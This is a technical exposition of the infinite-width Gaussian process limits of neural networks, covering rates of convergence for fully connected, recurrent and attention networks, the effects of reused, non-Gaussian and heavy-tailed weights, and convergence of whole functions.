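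Ayday and colleagues study oversmoothing, the tendency of node representations to become indistinguishable in deep networks. They find that the kernel of the graph convolutional network always loses the graph's community structure with depth, while the attention kernels can keep it, for instance when the communities are well separated or the position encodings are informative. They infer that real graph transformers could be trained to avoid oversmoothing. This is only a possibility, because a network with few heads may start further from the kernel, and training may lead it elsewhere.

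### Tracking every pair of tokens

For two inputs, the fully connected recursion tracks two variances and a covariance at each layer. The attention recursion tracks the covariance between every pair of tokens, because the output at one token depends on all of them. For two sequences of T tokens, these covariances form three T × T matrices. In the IMDb experiments, Hron and colleagues padded or cut each review to 1,000 tokens, so the covariance matrix between two reviews has a million entries.

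The expectation over softmax weights can be estimated by sampling the T² scores of one head. This doesn't require working with their full T² × T² covariance matrix, because that matrix has a product structure. If Ω = LLᵀ and Z is a T × T matrix of independent standard Gaussians, then LZLᵀ has exactly the same distribution as the scores for σ_Q = σ_K = 1. Sampling the scores this way takes on the order of T³ operations, as does multiplying the resulting weights with Ω.

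Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, use this computing time to derive a limit on what such networks can learn. In their definition, a transformer captures a task if it learns from instances up to some size and then handles instances of any larger size T after seeing only about log T further examples. An infinitely wide transformer in the kernel regime makes predictions by evaluating the kernel against its training examples, which takes about T³ steps. It can therefore capture a task only if some method solves most instances in roughly T³ steps, even though an infinite network can represent any function.

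The bound falls to about T², assuming that a finite transformer approaches the infinite one at the rate known for simpler networks. A single pass through a finite transformer takes on the order of T² steps, fewer than the kernel needs. Davidovich and Ringel trained finite transformers on six tasks. The models learned sorting, string matching and copying earlier patterns, but not shortest paths, minimum cuts or parsing context-free grammars. The T² bound rules out only the parsing task, so something else must explain why the networks failed at the two graph problems.

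The number of heads in practical models barely weakens this conclusion. A transformer with any fixed number of heads and layers takes only on the order of T² steps for one prediction, whether or not it is close to a Gaussian process. The infinite-head limit is needed for the harder case where the network can be arbitrarily large.

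## How fast finite networks approach the limit

Yang's theorem describes networks whose width goes to infinity, but it does not bound the error at any particular width. A network could satisfy it and still be far from Gaussian with a million neurons. A rate of convergence partly addresses this. It bounds the distance between the finite network's distribution and the Gaussian one by a constant times a power of the width n. Halving the bound takes four times as many neurons if it is proportional to 1/√n, and twice as many if it is proportional to 1/n.

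### Wasserstein distance

Most of these bounds use the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance needed to move one probability distribution onto another. Take two random vectors X and Y and construct them together in any way that leaves their separate distributions unchanged. Such a joint construction is a coupling. The Wasserstein distance of order p is the smallest value of

E[|X − Y|^p]^(1/p)

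over all couplings. For example, Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviations 1 and 1.1 are 0.1 apart for p = 2, because one can set X = z and Y = 1.1z with the same standard Gaussian z, and no other coupling does better.

Any coupling of the two distributions gives an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance between them, so one proves a rate by finding a coupling that gives a small bound. If a function of the outputs has slope at most 1, its averages under the two distributions differ by at most the Wasserstein distance of order 1.

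### Fully connected networks

Basteri and Trevisan (2022), in *Quantitative Gaussian Approximation of Randomly Initialized Deep Neural Networks*, proved the first explicit rate for deep networks. The weights and biases are independent Gaussians with the usual scaling, the nonlinearity φ is Lipschitz, and the set of inputs is finite. If the hidden layers have widths n₁, …, n_L and the network has d outputs, the distance of order 2 between the outputs and their Gaussian limit is at most

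C√d (1/√n₁ + … + 1/√n_L).

The constant C depends on φ, the inputs and the depth, but not on the widths. The narrowest layer dominates the sum. With widths of 100 and 10,000, the two terms are 0.1 and 0.01.

Given the hidden vectors, a single output is Gaussian, and its variance is the empirical kernel K_n. Because K_n averages n terms, it typically differs from its limit K by order 1/√n. Coupling the output √K_n·z with its limit √K·z, using the same standard Gaussian z, then gives a distance of order 1/√n between them.

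This coupling is wasteful, because K_n is too large in some draws and too small in others, and the errors largely cancel in the distribution of the output. Write K_n = K + δ. The characteristic function of the output is

E[exp(−½t²(K + δ))] = exp(−½t²K) · (1 − ½t²E[δ] + ⅛t⁴E[δ²] − …).

The term with E[δ²] is of order 1/n. With one hidden layer, K_n is an average of independent terms with mean K, so E[δ] is exactly zero. The output distribution therefore differs from the Gaussian by only order 1/n.

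The difference is large in practice. For one hidden layer of ReLU units, one input with x·x/m = 1, no biases and all weight variances equal to 1, K = 0.5 and K_n has variance 1.25/n. To leading order, the distances of order 1 are as follows.

| Width | Bound from sharing z | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.0067 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.00067 |
| 10,000 | 0.0050 | 0.000067 |

Basteri and Trevisan saw the faster rate in their simulations. Favaro, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks*, then proved it for one output at one input, for networks of any fixed depth whose limiting variance is positive at every layer. Their proof allows φ to grow polynomially. They also proved a matching lower bound, showing that the output's distance from a Gaussian is at least a constant times 1/n, even when the Gaussian has exactly the same variance as the output.

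A few months later, Trevisan (2023), in *Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Weights*, extended the 1/n rate to any finite set of inputs, several outputs and every order p. This result requires the conditions of the 2022 theorem and non-degeneracy, meaning that the limiting covariance matrix of the preactivations at these inputs is invertible in every layer. Without non-degeneracy, the theorem gives 1/√n. The lower bound of Favaro and colleagues implies that 1/n is the best possible rate.

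Non-degeneracy matters after the first layer. Given layer 1, the empirical kernel of layer 2 has mean F(S²), where F is the Gaussian expectation from the layer-by-layer proof and S² fluctuates around its limit Σ² by about 1/√n. If F is smooth at Σ², these fluctuations average out to first order, so the mean of F(S²) is within order 1/n of F(Σ²). F is smooth at invertible matrices but may not be at singular ones.

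As stated, the non-degeneracy condition includes the first layer. For inputs made of m numbers, the first covariance matrix has rank at most m + 1, so the theorem covers at most m + 1 inputs at once, or 3,073 for colour images of 32 × 32 pixels. The first-layer requirement can probably be dropped, since the first covariance matrix does not fluctuate. Trevisan leaves open whether non-degeneracy is necessary, but in some cases it clearly is not. For example, a ReLU network without biases satisfies f(2x) = 2f(x) at every width, so the covariance at x and 2x is singular, yet the pair converges as fast as f(x) alone.

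Both rates also hold for Bayesian prediction. With a Gaussian likelihood and fixed training and test inputs, Trevisan shows that the network's exact posterior is within order 1/n of the Gaussian process posterior in the non-degenerate case, and within order 1/√n otherwise.

For several inputs, Favaro and colleagues prove a bound of order 1/√n on the convex distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same convex set. They conjecture a bound of order 1/n. Trevisan's theorem does not settle this, because a Wasserstein bound implies only a weaker bound on the convex distance.

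### A rate for reused weights

These proofs need a new matrix at each layer. In July 2026, Agazzi and colleagues gave a bound without this requirement for every NETSOR program with Lipschitz nonlinearities.

They compare two versions of a program. The finite version multiplies by actual Gaussian matrices. The limiting version replaces each product Wh by a Gaussian vector with independent coordinates, whose covariances with the other products follow Yang's recursion, and applies the same nonlinearities to these vectors. Now stack all the vectors that the program computes, each divided by the square root of its dimension. By Theorem 1.2, for every p ≥ 1, the Wasserstein distance of order p between the two stacks is at most

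c · Σ 1/√m,

where the sum runs over the hidden widths m. A hidden width is the dimension of a vector that the program computes with one matrix and later feeds into another. A simple recurrent network has only one, the size of its state, so its bound is c/√n for any fixed number of steps.

For p = 2, this means one can construct the random network and its limit together so that the coordinates of every vector differ by at most c/√n in root mean square. The bound holds jointly for the states at all steps and for several sequences. By Corollary 1.3, every empirical kernel is also within order 1/√n of its limit.

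The price is the Lipschitz condition, checked above for the GRU and the LSTM, which excludes functions with jumps and functions like z².

### The coupling, line by line

The proof builds the finite and limiting versions from the same random noise. At a Nonlin line, both apply the same function φ to vectors that are already close, so the error grows by at most a factor of φ's Lipschitz constant.

At a MatMul line, Gaussian conditioning does the work. Suppose that W has already produced g = Wh and now produces g′ = Wh′. Write ḡ and ḡ′ for the limiting versions. Given everything earlier, both new vectors are Gaussian, and the proof builds them from one shared standard Gaussian vector Z:

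g′ = a_n g + s_n Z and ḡ′ = a ḡ + s Z.

Here a_n and s_n are the coefficients from the two-multiplication calculation, computed with the empirical kernels h·h/n, h·h′/n and h′·h′/n, while a and s use the limiting kernels. Subtracting gives

g′ − ḡ′ = a_n(g − ḡ) + (a_n − a)ḡ + (s_n − s)Z.

The first term is small because g comes from an earlier line. The other two are small if the empirical kernels are close to their limits.

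That closeness has two sources. The finite vectors are close to the limiting vectors by the induction hypothesis, so their inner products are close too. The limiting vectors have independent coordinates, so their inner products, divided by n, differ from the mean by an amount of order 1/√n. Corollary 1.3 follows from the theorem and is also used in its proof, but the argument is not circular because each line needs the corollary only for the lines before it.

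For example, in the ReLU program with a reused matrix, h is the vector of ones, g is exactly Gaussian and h′ = ReLU(g), so the first term vanishes. The coefficient a_n fluctuates around 0.399 with standard deviation 0.58/√n, and s_n fluctuates around 0.584 with standard deviation 0.61/√n. These fluctuations together give a root-mean-square difference of about 0.85/√n per coordinate. At width 100 this is 0.085, while the coordinate itself has a standard deviation of 0.71.

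When there are many earlier products, Agazzi and colleagues write the conditional mean as a combination of the noise vectors from earlier lines. These vectors are identical in the two versions, so only the coefficients differ, and the coefficients are again functions of the kernels.

This step requires the coefficients to be smooth functions of the kernels, and they are not if h′ is a linear combination of earlier vectors in the limit. The proof removes such lines from the program beforehand. As in Yang's proof, the linear relation also holds at finite width, so replacing the redundant product with the same combination of earlier products does not change the program's distribution. Draws in which the kernels are far from their limits are rare enough to contribute little.

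### What the constant hides

The constant c depends on p, the inputs, the nonlinearities and the program, including its number of lines. Agazzi and colleagues do not compute it. In their version of the program, each step of a simple recurrent network adds three lines and each further sequence adds its own lines, so c may grow with the length and number of the sequences.

The proof suggests that one way the constant can grow is through errors that pass from line to line and may be amplified. For fully connected networks, where the constant is explicit, Basteri and Trevisan find that each layer's contribution shrinks or grows exponentially with depth, depending on the weight variances and φ.

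The other is specific to reuse. The proof bounds s_n − s using s_n² − s², which introduces a factor of about 1/(2s). In the earlier example where an erf network reads the same token repeatedly, the hidden vectors at successive steps become increasingly similar. The part of each new vector that the previous one does not predict has variance 0.198 at step 2, 0.092 at step 3 and 0.044 at step 4. Since s² is at most this large, the factor 1/(2s) keeps growing. The true error may not grow, because the fluctuations of s_n² usually shrink together with s².

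### Attention

For attention, Agazzi and colleagues use a restricted form of NETSOR+. Its scalars are empirical kernels of two vectors, or Lipschitz functions of other scalars, such as the softmax. In the limiting version, every scalar is a fixed number. A coordinatewise function φ(x; s) with scalar parameters s must satisfy

|φ(x; s) − φ(y; t)| ≤ C(1 + |s| + |t|)|x − y| + C(1 + |x| + |y|)|s − t|.

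Attention outputs a weighted sum of values, which satisfies this condition even though it is not Lipschitz in the values and weights jointly. Layer normalisation with a small constant added to the variance also satisfies it.

Theorem 2.4 gives the same bound, c · Σ 1/√m, for all vectors and scalars jointly. The dimension of the queries and keys counts as one of the hidden widths m, because the attention scores sum over it. For a head of dimension 128, the bound's sum contains a term 1/√128 ≈ 0.09, however wide the rest of the model is.

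The theorem also assumes that the preactivations are jointly non-degenerate in the limit, meaning that no linear combination of them has zero variance. The proof for the basic language could remove redundant products, but that doesn't work here because a linear relation may hold only in the limit, as in the earlier example of uniform attention.

Taken literally, the assumption also excludes a sentence that repeats a word, if the token vectors carry no position information, and a sentence with more tokens than the input vectors have entries. In both cases the token vectors are linearly dependent, and so are their queries. But these dependences hold exactly at every width, so one can rewrite the program without the redundant products.

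The theorem does not cover attention scores divided by √n, because they stay random in the limit. The outputs then converge to a Gaussian mixture, so their distance to any Gaussian process does not shrink to zero.

### The simulations of 2026

Agazzi and colleagues also measured the distance to the limit for four architectures. At each width they drew 5,000 independent networks and compared their scalar outputs with the limiting distribution, which they computed by numerical integration. They used the sliced Wasserstein distance, which for scalars is the ordinary Wasserstein distance of order 1. They then fitted a straight line to the log of the distance against the log of the width. A rate of 1/n corresponds to a slope of −1, and 1/√n to −0.5.

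| Architecture | Fitted slope | Proved rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | −0.72 | 1/n |
| Fully connected, deep (L = 4) | −0.92 | 1/n |
| Residual network | −0.80 | 1/√n |
| Recurrent network, five steps | −0.58 | 1/√n |

The slopes for fully connected networks fall short of −1 because of sampling error. Even if all 5,000 outputs came from the limiting distribution, the measured distance between their histogram and that distribution would be of order 1/√5,000 ≈ 0.014. For the ReLU network with one hidden layer in the example above, the sampling error is about 0.013, and the true distance of 0.67/n drops below it at a width of about 50. Agazzi and colleagues put this width at about 70, the square root of 5,000.

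They expect the slope to flatten towards −0.5 beyond that width, and take steeper slopes as a sign that convergence is visible above the noise. But the number of networks is the same at every width, so the sampling error does not depend on n, and the curve should flatten towards a slope of 0. A slope of −0.5 would appear only if the number of sampled networks grew in proportion to the width. The fitted slopes therefore combine a steep part at small widths with a flat part at large ones, and depend on the range of widths fitted. The deep network's steeper slope may mean only that it is further from Gaussian than the shallow one and so stays above the noise up to larger widths.

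The recurrent slope of −0.58 is therefore weak evidence about the convergence rate. It could come from a 1/n rate whose error falls below the noise partway through the range, or from a 1/√n rate with slightly faster decay at the smallest widths, and a single fitted slope without an error margin cannot distinguish the two. The experiment also compares against the limiting distribution at one step at a time, which depends only on the variance at that step. In a simple recurrent network this variance is the same whether or not the weights are reused, so the experiment does not test the covariances across time.

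### Kernels converge more slowly than outputs

Yang measured the 1/√n rate for the empirical kernels of the recurrent network, the GRU and the transformer, not for their output distributions. That measurement has no comparable floor, because each network has its own kernel error and 100 networks per width are enough to estimate the typical size of that error.

A kernel that averages over n coordinates generally fluctuates by order 1/√n, so it cannot generally converge faster than that. Corollary 1.3 proves this rate as an upper bound for programs with Lipschitz functions. The outputs may still converge at a 1/n rate, because their distribution averages over all draws of the weights and errors of opposite sign cancel. Yang's measurement therefore neither supports nor rules out the 1/n rate for recurrent networks.

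### Is 1/n proved for any network with reused weights?

For networks that use the same matrix at several steps, the proved rate is still 1/√n. Agazzi and colleagues state that they do not claim a 1/n theorem beyond fully connected networks. *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (October 2026) also gives 1/√n as the known rate for general programs. Trevisan's proof lets one matrix act on several vectors within a layer, as multiple inputs require. Trevisan suggests that the proof may extend to convolutional and graph networks, but it still uses a new matrix for each layer.

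The expansion of the characteristic function also applies to a recurrent network with an independent Gaussian readout, where δ is the error of the empirical kernel. Corollary 1.3 implies that E[δ²] is of order 1/n. The faster rate also requires E[δ] to be of order 1/n, but the corollary gives only 1/√n.

In a fully connected network, each layer's weight matrix is independent of everything before it, so the mean of each empirical kernel follows directly from the covariance one layer below. When a matrix is reused, the new preactivation at a coordinate contains multiples of the old ones at the same coordinate, with random coefficients a_n that also depend on those old values. Each coordinate contributes only order 1/n to a_n, so a bias of order 1/n in the kernel is plausible when the limiting covariances are invertible, but a proof would have to track this dependence through every step.

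## Long sequences, non-Gaussian weights and convergence of whole functions

Yang's theorem keeps the sequence length fixed as the width grows, assumes Gaussian weight matrices and describes the outputs only at finitely many inputs. But practitioners run recurrent networks on sequences of thousands of tokens, and many draw the initial weights from a uniform distribution.

### Settling states and chaotic states

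Suppose a simple recurrent network reads the same token at every step and the slope of φ is at most 1. If two copies with the same weights start from different states h₀ and h₀′, each step multiplies the distance between their states by at most ‖W‖, the operator norm of W, which is the most that W can stretch any vector. For Gaussian weights, ‖W‖ converges to 2σ_w as n grows.

If 2σ_w < 1, the distance shrinks by a fixed factor at every step, at every large width. The state settles to a fixed point, and errors from early steps shrink toward zero. We can therefore pick a number of steps after which the state has almost settled, and then a width at which the states up to that step are close to their Gaussian limit. The same width works for every longer sequence, so width and length can go to infinity in either order.

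With larger weights the two copies may separate. Let φ = erf and σ_w² = 4, without input or bias. Once the variance of the preactivations settles at about 2.51, the factor χ from the mean-field theory of Chen and colleagues is 1.53, so the squared distance between two nearby states grows by about 53% per step. A squared difference of 1/n per neuron reaches order one after roughly log n/log χ steps, which is 22 steps at width 10,000 and only 11 more at width one million.

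A proof that couples each neuron to its limiting version can therefore control a chaotic network only for a number of steps proportional to log n. The Gaussian limit may still describe the network after that, because the kernel averages over neurons and can stay accurate even when individual neurons diverge from their coupled versions. Touboul simulated continuous-time networks with noise and strong random weights, using up to 8,000 neurons and running them for much longer than their correlation time, and saw no deviation from the limit. This is encouraging, but the noise and continuous time make these networks a different model.

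Experiments in *Asymptotic Stability in Reservoir Computing* (2022) apply the two-copies test to reservoirs. They feed both copies the same input and compare the distance between them, at several widths, with the recurrent kernel's prediction.

### A linear network where the order matters

In Yang's linear example, the largest eigenvalue of W causes exponential growth only if the number of multiplications by W increases with the width. For σ_w = 1 and a standard Gaussian vector x, |Wᵏx|²/n converges to 1 for every fixed k as the width n goes to infinity.

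*Revisiting Glorot Initialization for Long-Range Linear Recurrences* (Bar, Seleznova and colleagues, 2025) works out how many multiplications this takes. For complex Gaussian weights, it proves a lower bound on the mean of |Wᵏx|² that grows exponentially once k is well beyond √n. The mean of |Wᵏx|²/n also has an exact formula in this case, and for k = c√n it tends to sinh(c²/2)/(c²/2) as n grows. The exact values at width 10,000 are as follows.

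| Steps k | Mean of \|Wᵏx\|²/n | Value if the width goes to infinity first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.04 | 1 |
| 200 | 1.82 | 1 |
| 300 | 9.90 | 1 |
| 400 | 177 | 1 |

With a fresh matrix at every step, the mean is exactly 1 for any width n and any number of steps k. Only the fluctuations around it grow, becoming large when k is comparable to n. Reusing the matrix therefore causes problems after about √n steps instead of about n.

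In the infinite-width limit, each past input contributes 1 to the variance of the hidden state, so the variance grows linearly in t. Bar and colleagues describe the growth of the hidden state at fixed length as logarithmic in t, but that is the growth of their lower bound.

Their remedy is to shrink W slightly, so that its largest eigenvalue falls below 1 in about 86% of draws. Linear networks with the standard initialisation failed to train on three benchmarks with sequences of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens. The rescaled version reached 81.5% on CIFAR-10 images read pixel by pixel, compared with 76.4% for a cruder fix that halves the weight variance. The cruder fix did better on film reviews, with 88.7% against 87.6%.

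### Infinite depth with reused weights

A deep equilibrium model applies one layer repeatedly, with the same input each time, until the state stops changing. The readout then acts on this fixed point. The model is a recurrent network that receives the same token at every step. Its number of steps is infinite at every width, so by definition the limit in steps is taken before the limit in width.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Wide Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, proved that such a model converges to a Gaussian process if 2√2σ_w < 1, or equivalently σ_w² < 1/8. The empirical kernel has the same limit whether width or depth goes to infinity first or both grow together. This limit is the kernel that Yang's recursion approaches as the number of steps increases. The proof uses √2σ_w as the limiting operator norm of W, but the correct value is 2σ_w. The theorem still holds for φ with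 slope at most 1, because the condition keeps the correct norm below 0.71.

For example, let φ be ReLU, σ_w² = 0.1 and σ_v² = 1, with no bias, and let the input contribute variance 1 at each step. ReLU halves the second moment, so the preactivation variance follows q → 1 + 0.05q. Its values are 1, 1.05, 1.0525 and so on, converging to 1/0.95 ≈ 1.053. The output variance converges to half of this, 0.526.

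The condition on σ_w is stricter than the infinite-width recursion requires. In the limit, the covariance rule implies that multiplying two successive hidden vectors by W scales the squared distance between them by σ_w². The distance between successive states therefore shrinks whenever σ_w < 1. For σ_w between 0.5 and 1, W stretches some vectors, but typically not the differences between the network's own states. A contraction argument based on the operator norm cannot take this into account.

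Gao and colleagues contrast their result with fully connected networks, where the two limits generally do not commute. Weight reuse does not explain the difference, because a network with a fresh matrix in every layer, the same small σ_w and the input added at each layer has the same kernel, and the influence of its early layers also decays geometrically. The state of this network never converges, since each new matrix changes it, but the distribution of the state does.

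In an ordinary fully connected network the input enters only once, and depth proportional to width gives the Gaussian mixture described earlier. Celli (2026), in *Wide neural networks with general weights*, proves that the Gaussian limit holds when the depth grows no faster than a constant times (log₂ n)^(1/3), which is only 2.7 at a width n of one million. Celli notes that this condition is not sharp. For ReLU or identity activations with Gaussian weights, a single input and suitable variances, the error is of order L/n at depth L, which allows any depth that is small compared with the width.

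### Longer sequences with smaller steps

The two limits also commute if each step changes the state less as the number of steps grows. Muça Cirone, Lemercier and Salvi (2023), in *Neural signature kernels as infinite-width-depth-limits of controlled ResNets*, study a residual recurrent network that reads a continuous path x(t) on the interval from 0 to 1, cut into M steps:

S_{i+1} = S_i + Σ_k (A_kφ(S_i) + b_k)Δx_k.

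Here Δx_k is the change in coordinate k of the path during the step, and the matrices A_k and biases b_k are the same at every step. A finer cut gives more steps but smaller changes, so the total effect stays bounded. The outputs converge to a Gaussian process whose kernel is K(1,1), where K solves

∂²K/∂s∂t = (σ_A² E[φ(z)φ(z′)] + σ_b²) x′(s)·y′(t)

for two paths x and y, and (z,z′) has the variances K of x at time s and of y at time t, and their covariance K(s,t). This is the recursion for reused weights in continuous time. For Lipschitz φ the limits in M and n can be exchanged.

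Reusing the same weights at every step still affects the kernel. For example, when φ is the identity, the input is the one-dimensional path x(t) = t, σ_A = 1, there is no bias and the initial state has variance 1, the output variance with shared weights is the sum of 1/(k!)² over all k ≥ 0, about 2.28. With fresh weights at each step, scaled so that their effects add up to a finite total, the variance is e ≈ 2.72.

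For attention, the number of tokens T plays the role of the number of steps, and the proofs also keep it fixed. The requirement looks mild when W_Q and W_K are independent and the scores are divided by n. With unit variances, each score has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, and the largest of T scores is about √(2 log T/n). At n = 1,024 and a million tokens, the largest score is about 0.16, so the attention weights remain close to uniform.

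### Non-Gaussian weights

Gaussian conditioning relies on the rotational symmetry of the Gaussian distribution, which uniform or random-sign weights lack. Another method replaces the entries of W with Gaussian ones, one at a time, and adds up the resulting changes in an average over neurons. If the old and new entries have the same mean and variance, the first two terms of a Taylor expansion agree on average. The third term contains the cube of an entry, which is of order n^(−3/2), and a factor of order 1/n for the influence of a single entry on the average. The n² replacements together change the average by about n² · n^(−5/2) = 1/√n. The argument requires smooth functions and weights without heavy tails.

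In 2022 Eugene Golikov and Greg Yang extended tensor programs to non-Gaussian matrices. In the setting used by *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023), the matrix entries are independent with mean zero and variance 1/n, and their higher moments shrink with n at the same rate as those of a Gaussian. To allow such matrices, the setting requires smooth nonlinearities whose derivatives grow at most polynomially. The programs can express recurrent networks, gates, and attention with scores divided by n, so networks built from tanh, erf, sigmoids and the softmax are covered. ReLU is not smooth, so the condition as stated excludes it.

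That setting keeps the program's initial vectors Gaussian, which matters for the first layer. Each coordinate of Ux is a sum over the m entries of the input, and m stays fixed, so no central limit theorem applies. Suppose the input has a single nonzero entry, as when U is a table of word embeddings, with x·x/m = 1 and random signs as weights. Every coordinate of Ux is then 1 or −1. With φ = erf, the hidden vector has mean square erf(1)² ≈ 0.710, whereas Gaussian weights give 0.465. The outputs still converge to a Gaussian process, but with a different kernel. In Boris Hanin's theorem for fully connected networks, which Celli restates, the first step therefore uses the actual distribution of the first layer, and later steps use Gaussians.

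A fully connected network converges to a Gaussian process if φ is bounded and continuous and the weights are independent copies of one variable with finite variance, divided by √n. The central limit theorem then makes each layer Gaussian in the limit, given the one below. Stronger assumptions are used to bound the error. According to *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), almost all such bounds assume Gaussian weights. Celli's bound covers independent, identically distributed weights with enough finite moments, Lipschitz φ and Gaussian biases. It is of order 1/√n for one input, and also for several inputs under further conditions on φ and on the limiting covariance matrix. For one input and bounded φ, Celli obtains the same 1/n rate as for Gaussian weights, for a suitable range of variances.

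For reused weights, Moynot and Samuelides allowed non-Gaussian weights with Gaussian tails in 2002, in a discrete-time model with noise, but their estimates blow up as the time step shrinks. Touboul proves the continuous-time version for weights with such tails, showing that the probability that the distribution of the neurons' trajectories lies further than a given distance from its limit is at most C/log n. In Touboul's simulations, much heavier tails also led to the same limit. With log-normal weights and 8,000 neurons, the distance to the limit was only 1.04 times the distance for 8,000 independent draws from the limit. With power-law weights of tail exponent 2.5, whose variance is barely finite, the distance still fell, but more slowly.

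### Sparse, low-rank and orthogonal matrices

If each entry of a sparse weight matrix is nonzero with a fixed probability, independently of the others, the entries are still independent with well-behaved moments, so Golikov and Yang's conditions hold. The conditions fail if each neuron keeps about d incoming connections however wide the layer is. Each preactivation is then a sum of about d terms, and for Gaussian weights and a hidden vector of ones, its excess kurtosis is 3/d, or 0.3 when d is 10.

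The limit for low-rank matrices similarly depends on whether the rank r grows with the width n. Suppose W = AB, where B is r × n, A is n × r, and both have independent Gaussian entries. Multiplying by W takes two lines of a NETSOR program, so Yang's theorem applies if r grows with n, however slowly. If r stays fixed, every coordinate of Wh depends on the same r random numbers Bh, just as the neurons of an attention layer share their scores. A readout of Wh then converges to a Gaussian mixture with excess kurtosis 6/r, which is 0.75 for r = 8.

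None of these theorems covers random orthogonal matrices, because their entries are dependent. But the calculation for two multiplications applies. Given g = Wh, an orthogonal W still acts as a random rotation on everything perpendicular to h, and the coordinates of a randomly rotated vector are nearly independent Gaussians at large width. The limiting covariances are therefore the same as for Gaussian weights with σ_w = 1. With orthogonal W, the growth over long sequences in the table above does not occur, since |Wᵏx| = |x| for every k.

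### Heavy tails

The Gaussian limit fails when the readout weights have infinite variance. If the weights are independent standard Cauchy variables and the output is divided by n instead of √n, then given the hidden vector y, the output is exactly Cauchy with scale (1/n)Σ|y_α|, because a weighted sum of independent Cauchy variables is again Cauchy. This scale converges to a constant, so the output converges to a Cauchy variable, which has no finite variance. Across several inputs, the limiting outputs form a stable process.

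Heavy-tailed weights in the hidden matrices alone need not prevent a Gaussian limit. In a fully connected network with bounded φ, the neurons of a layer are still independent given the layer below, so the empirical kernel converges to a constant. A Gaussian readout then gives Gaussian outputs, although the preactivations have infinite variance and the kernel follows a different recursion. The same reasoning applies to layers with a fixed number of connections per neuron.

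Touboul conjectures that, with reused weights, the population of neurons converges to a self-consistent equation driven by a stable process instead of a Gaussian one. The equation has a solution for every tail exponent between 0 and 2, and simulations with up to 8,000 neurons agree with it, but convergence of the network is unproved. A few very large weights dominate each neuron's input, so the neurons do not become alike. In one simulated network, the variance of the input weights differed by several orders of magnitude between neurons. If the conjecture is true, a Gaussian readout from such a network at one input would still have a Gaussian limit, because the readout averages over the population.

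### From finitely many inputs to whole functions

Random functions can converge in distribution at every finite set of inputs while their maximum does not converge to the maximum of the limit. For example, suppose a random function on the interval from 0 to 1 is zero except for a spike of height 1 and width 1/n at a random place. At any fixed inputs it converges to zero as n grows, but its maximum is always 1. Convergence of whole functions, meaning convergence in distribution in the space of continuous functions on a bounded closed set, rules this out. It implies, for instance, that the probability of the largest output exceeding a given level converges to the corresponding probability for the Gaussian process, except possibly at isolated levels.

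The missing ingredient is tightness: for any ε > 0, one compact set of functions contains the network's function with probability at least 1 − ε at every width. Kolmogorov's criterion gives a practical test. For inputs of dimension d, it is enough that

E|f(x) − f(x′)|ᵖ ≤ C|x − x′|ᵖ

for some p > d and a constant C that does not depend on n, in addition to convergence at finitely many inputs.

Hanin proves convergence of whole functions for fully connected networks whose weights have finite moments of every order, and Favaro and colleagues added error bounds for whole functions when the weights are Gaussian. Bassetti (2026), in *Gaussian equivalence for CNN with non-Gaussian weights*, extends the convergence to convolutional networks, which draw new filters in every layer. Yang states that tightness would give convergence of whole functions but does not prove tightness. Muça Cirone and colleagues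 also prove convergence only at finitely many paths.

For a simple recurrent network with Lipschitz φ and a fixed number of steps, the criterion takes a few lines to check. Let the slope of φ be at most 1 and compare the outputs after step T for two sequences. Given all the other weights, f(x) − f(x′) is Gaussian with variance at most σ_v²|h_T − h_T′|²/n. Applying the update rule repeatedly gives

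|h_T − h_T′| ≤ ‖U‖ Σ_s ‖W‖^(T−s) |x_s − x_s′|.

The moments of ‖W‖ and ‖U‖/√n stay bounded as n grows, so the inequality in Kolmogorov's criterion holds for every p, including p > mT. Together with Yang's theorem, this proves that the network converges as a whole function on any bounded closed set of sequences of length T. The constant contains powers of ‖W‖ up to T − 1, so the argument does not give a bound uniform in T when σ_w is large.

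The same estimate works for GRUs and LSTMs with sigmoid gates, tanh activations and zero initial states, since these also meet the Lipschitz condition. It also works for attention with scores divided by n, because the differences between scores are then bounded by products of vector norms divided by n, and the softmax is Lipschitz. Layer normalisation again needs the small constant in its denominator.

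For a discontinuous nonlinearity such as φ = sign, Yang's theorem holds at finitely many inputs, but every finite network computes a piecewise constant function, which is not in the space of continuous functions.

A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length has only finitely many possible inputs, so convergence at every finite set of inputs is also convergence of the whole function. However, the set of all possible inputs is enormous, and a good approximation on all of it at once may require far greater width than a good approximation on a few sentences.
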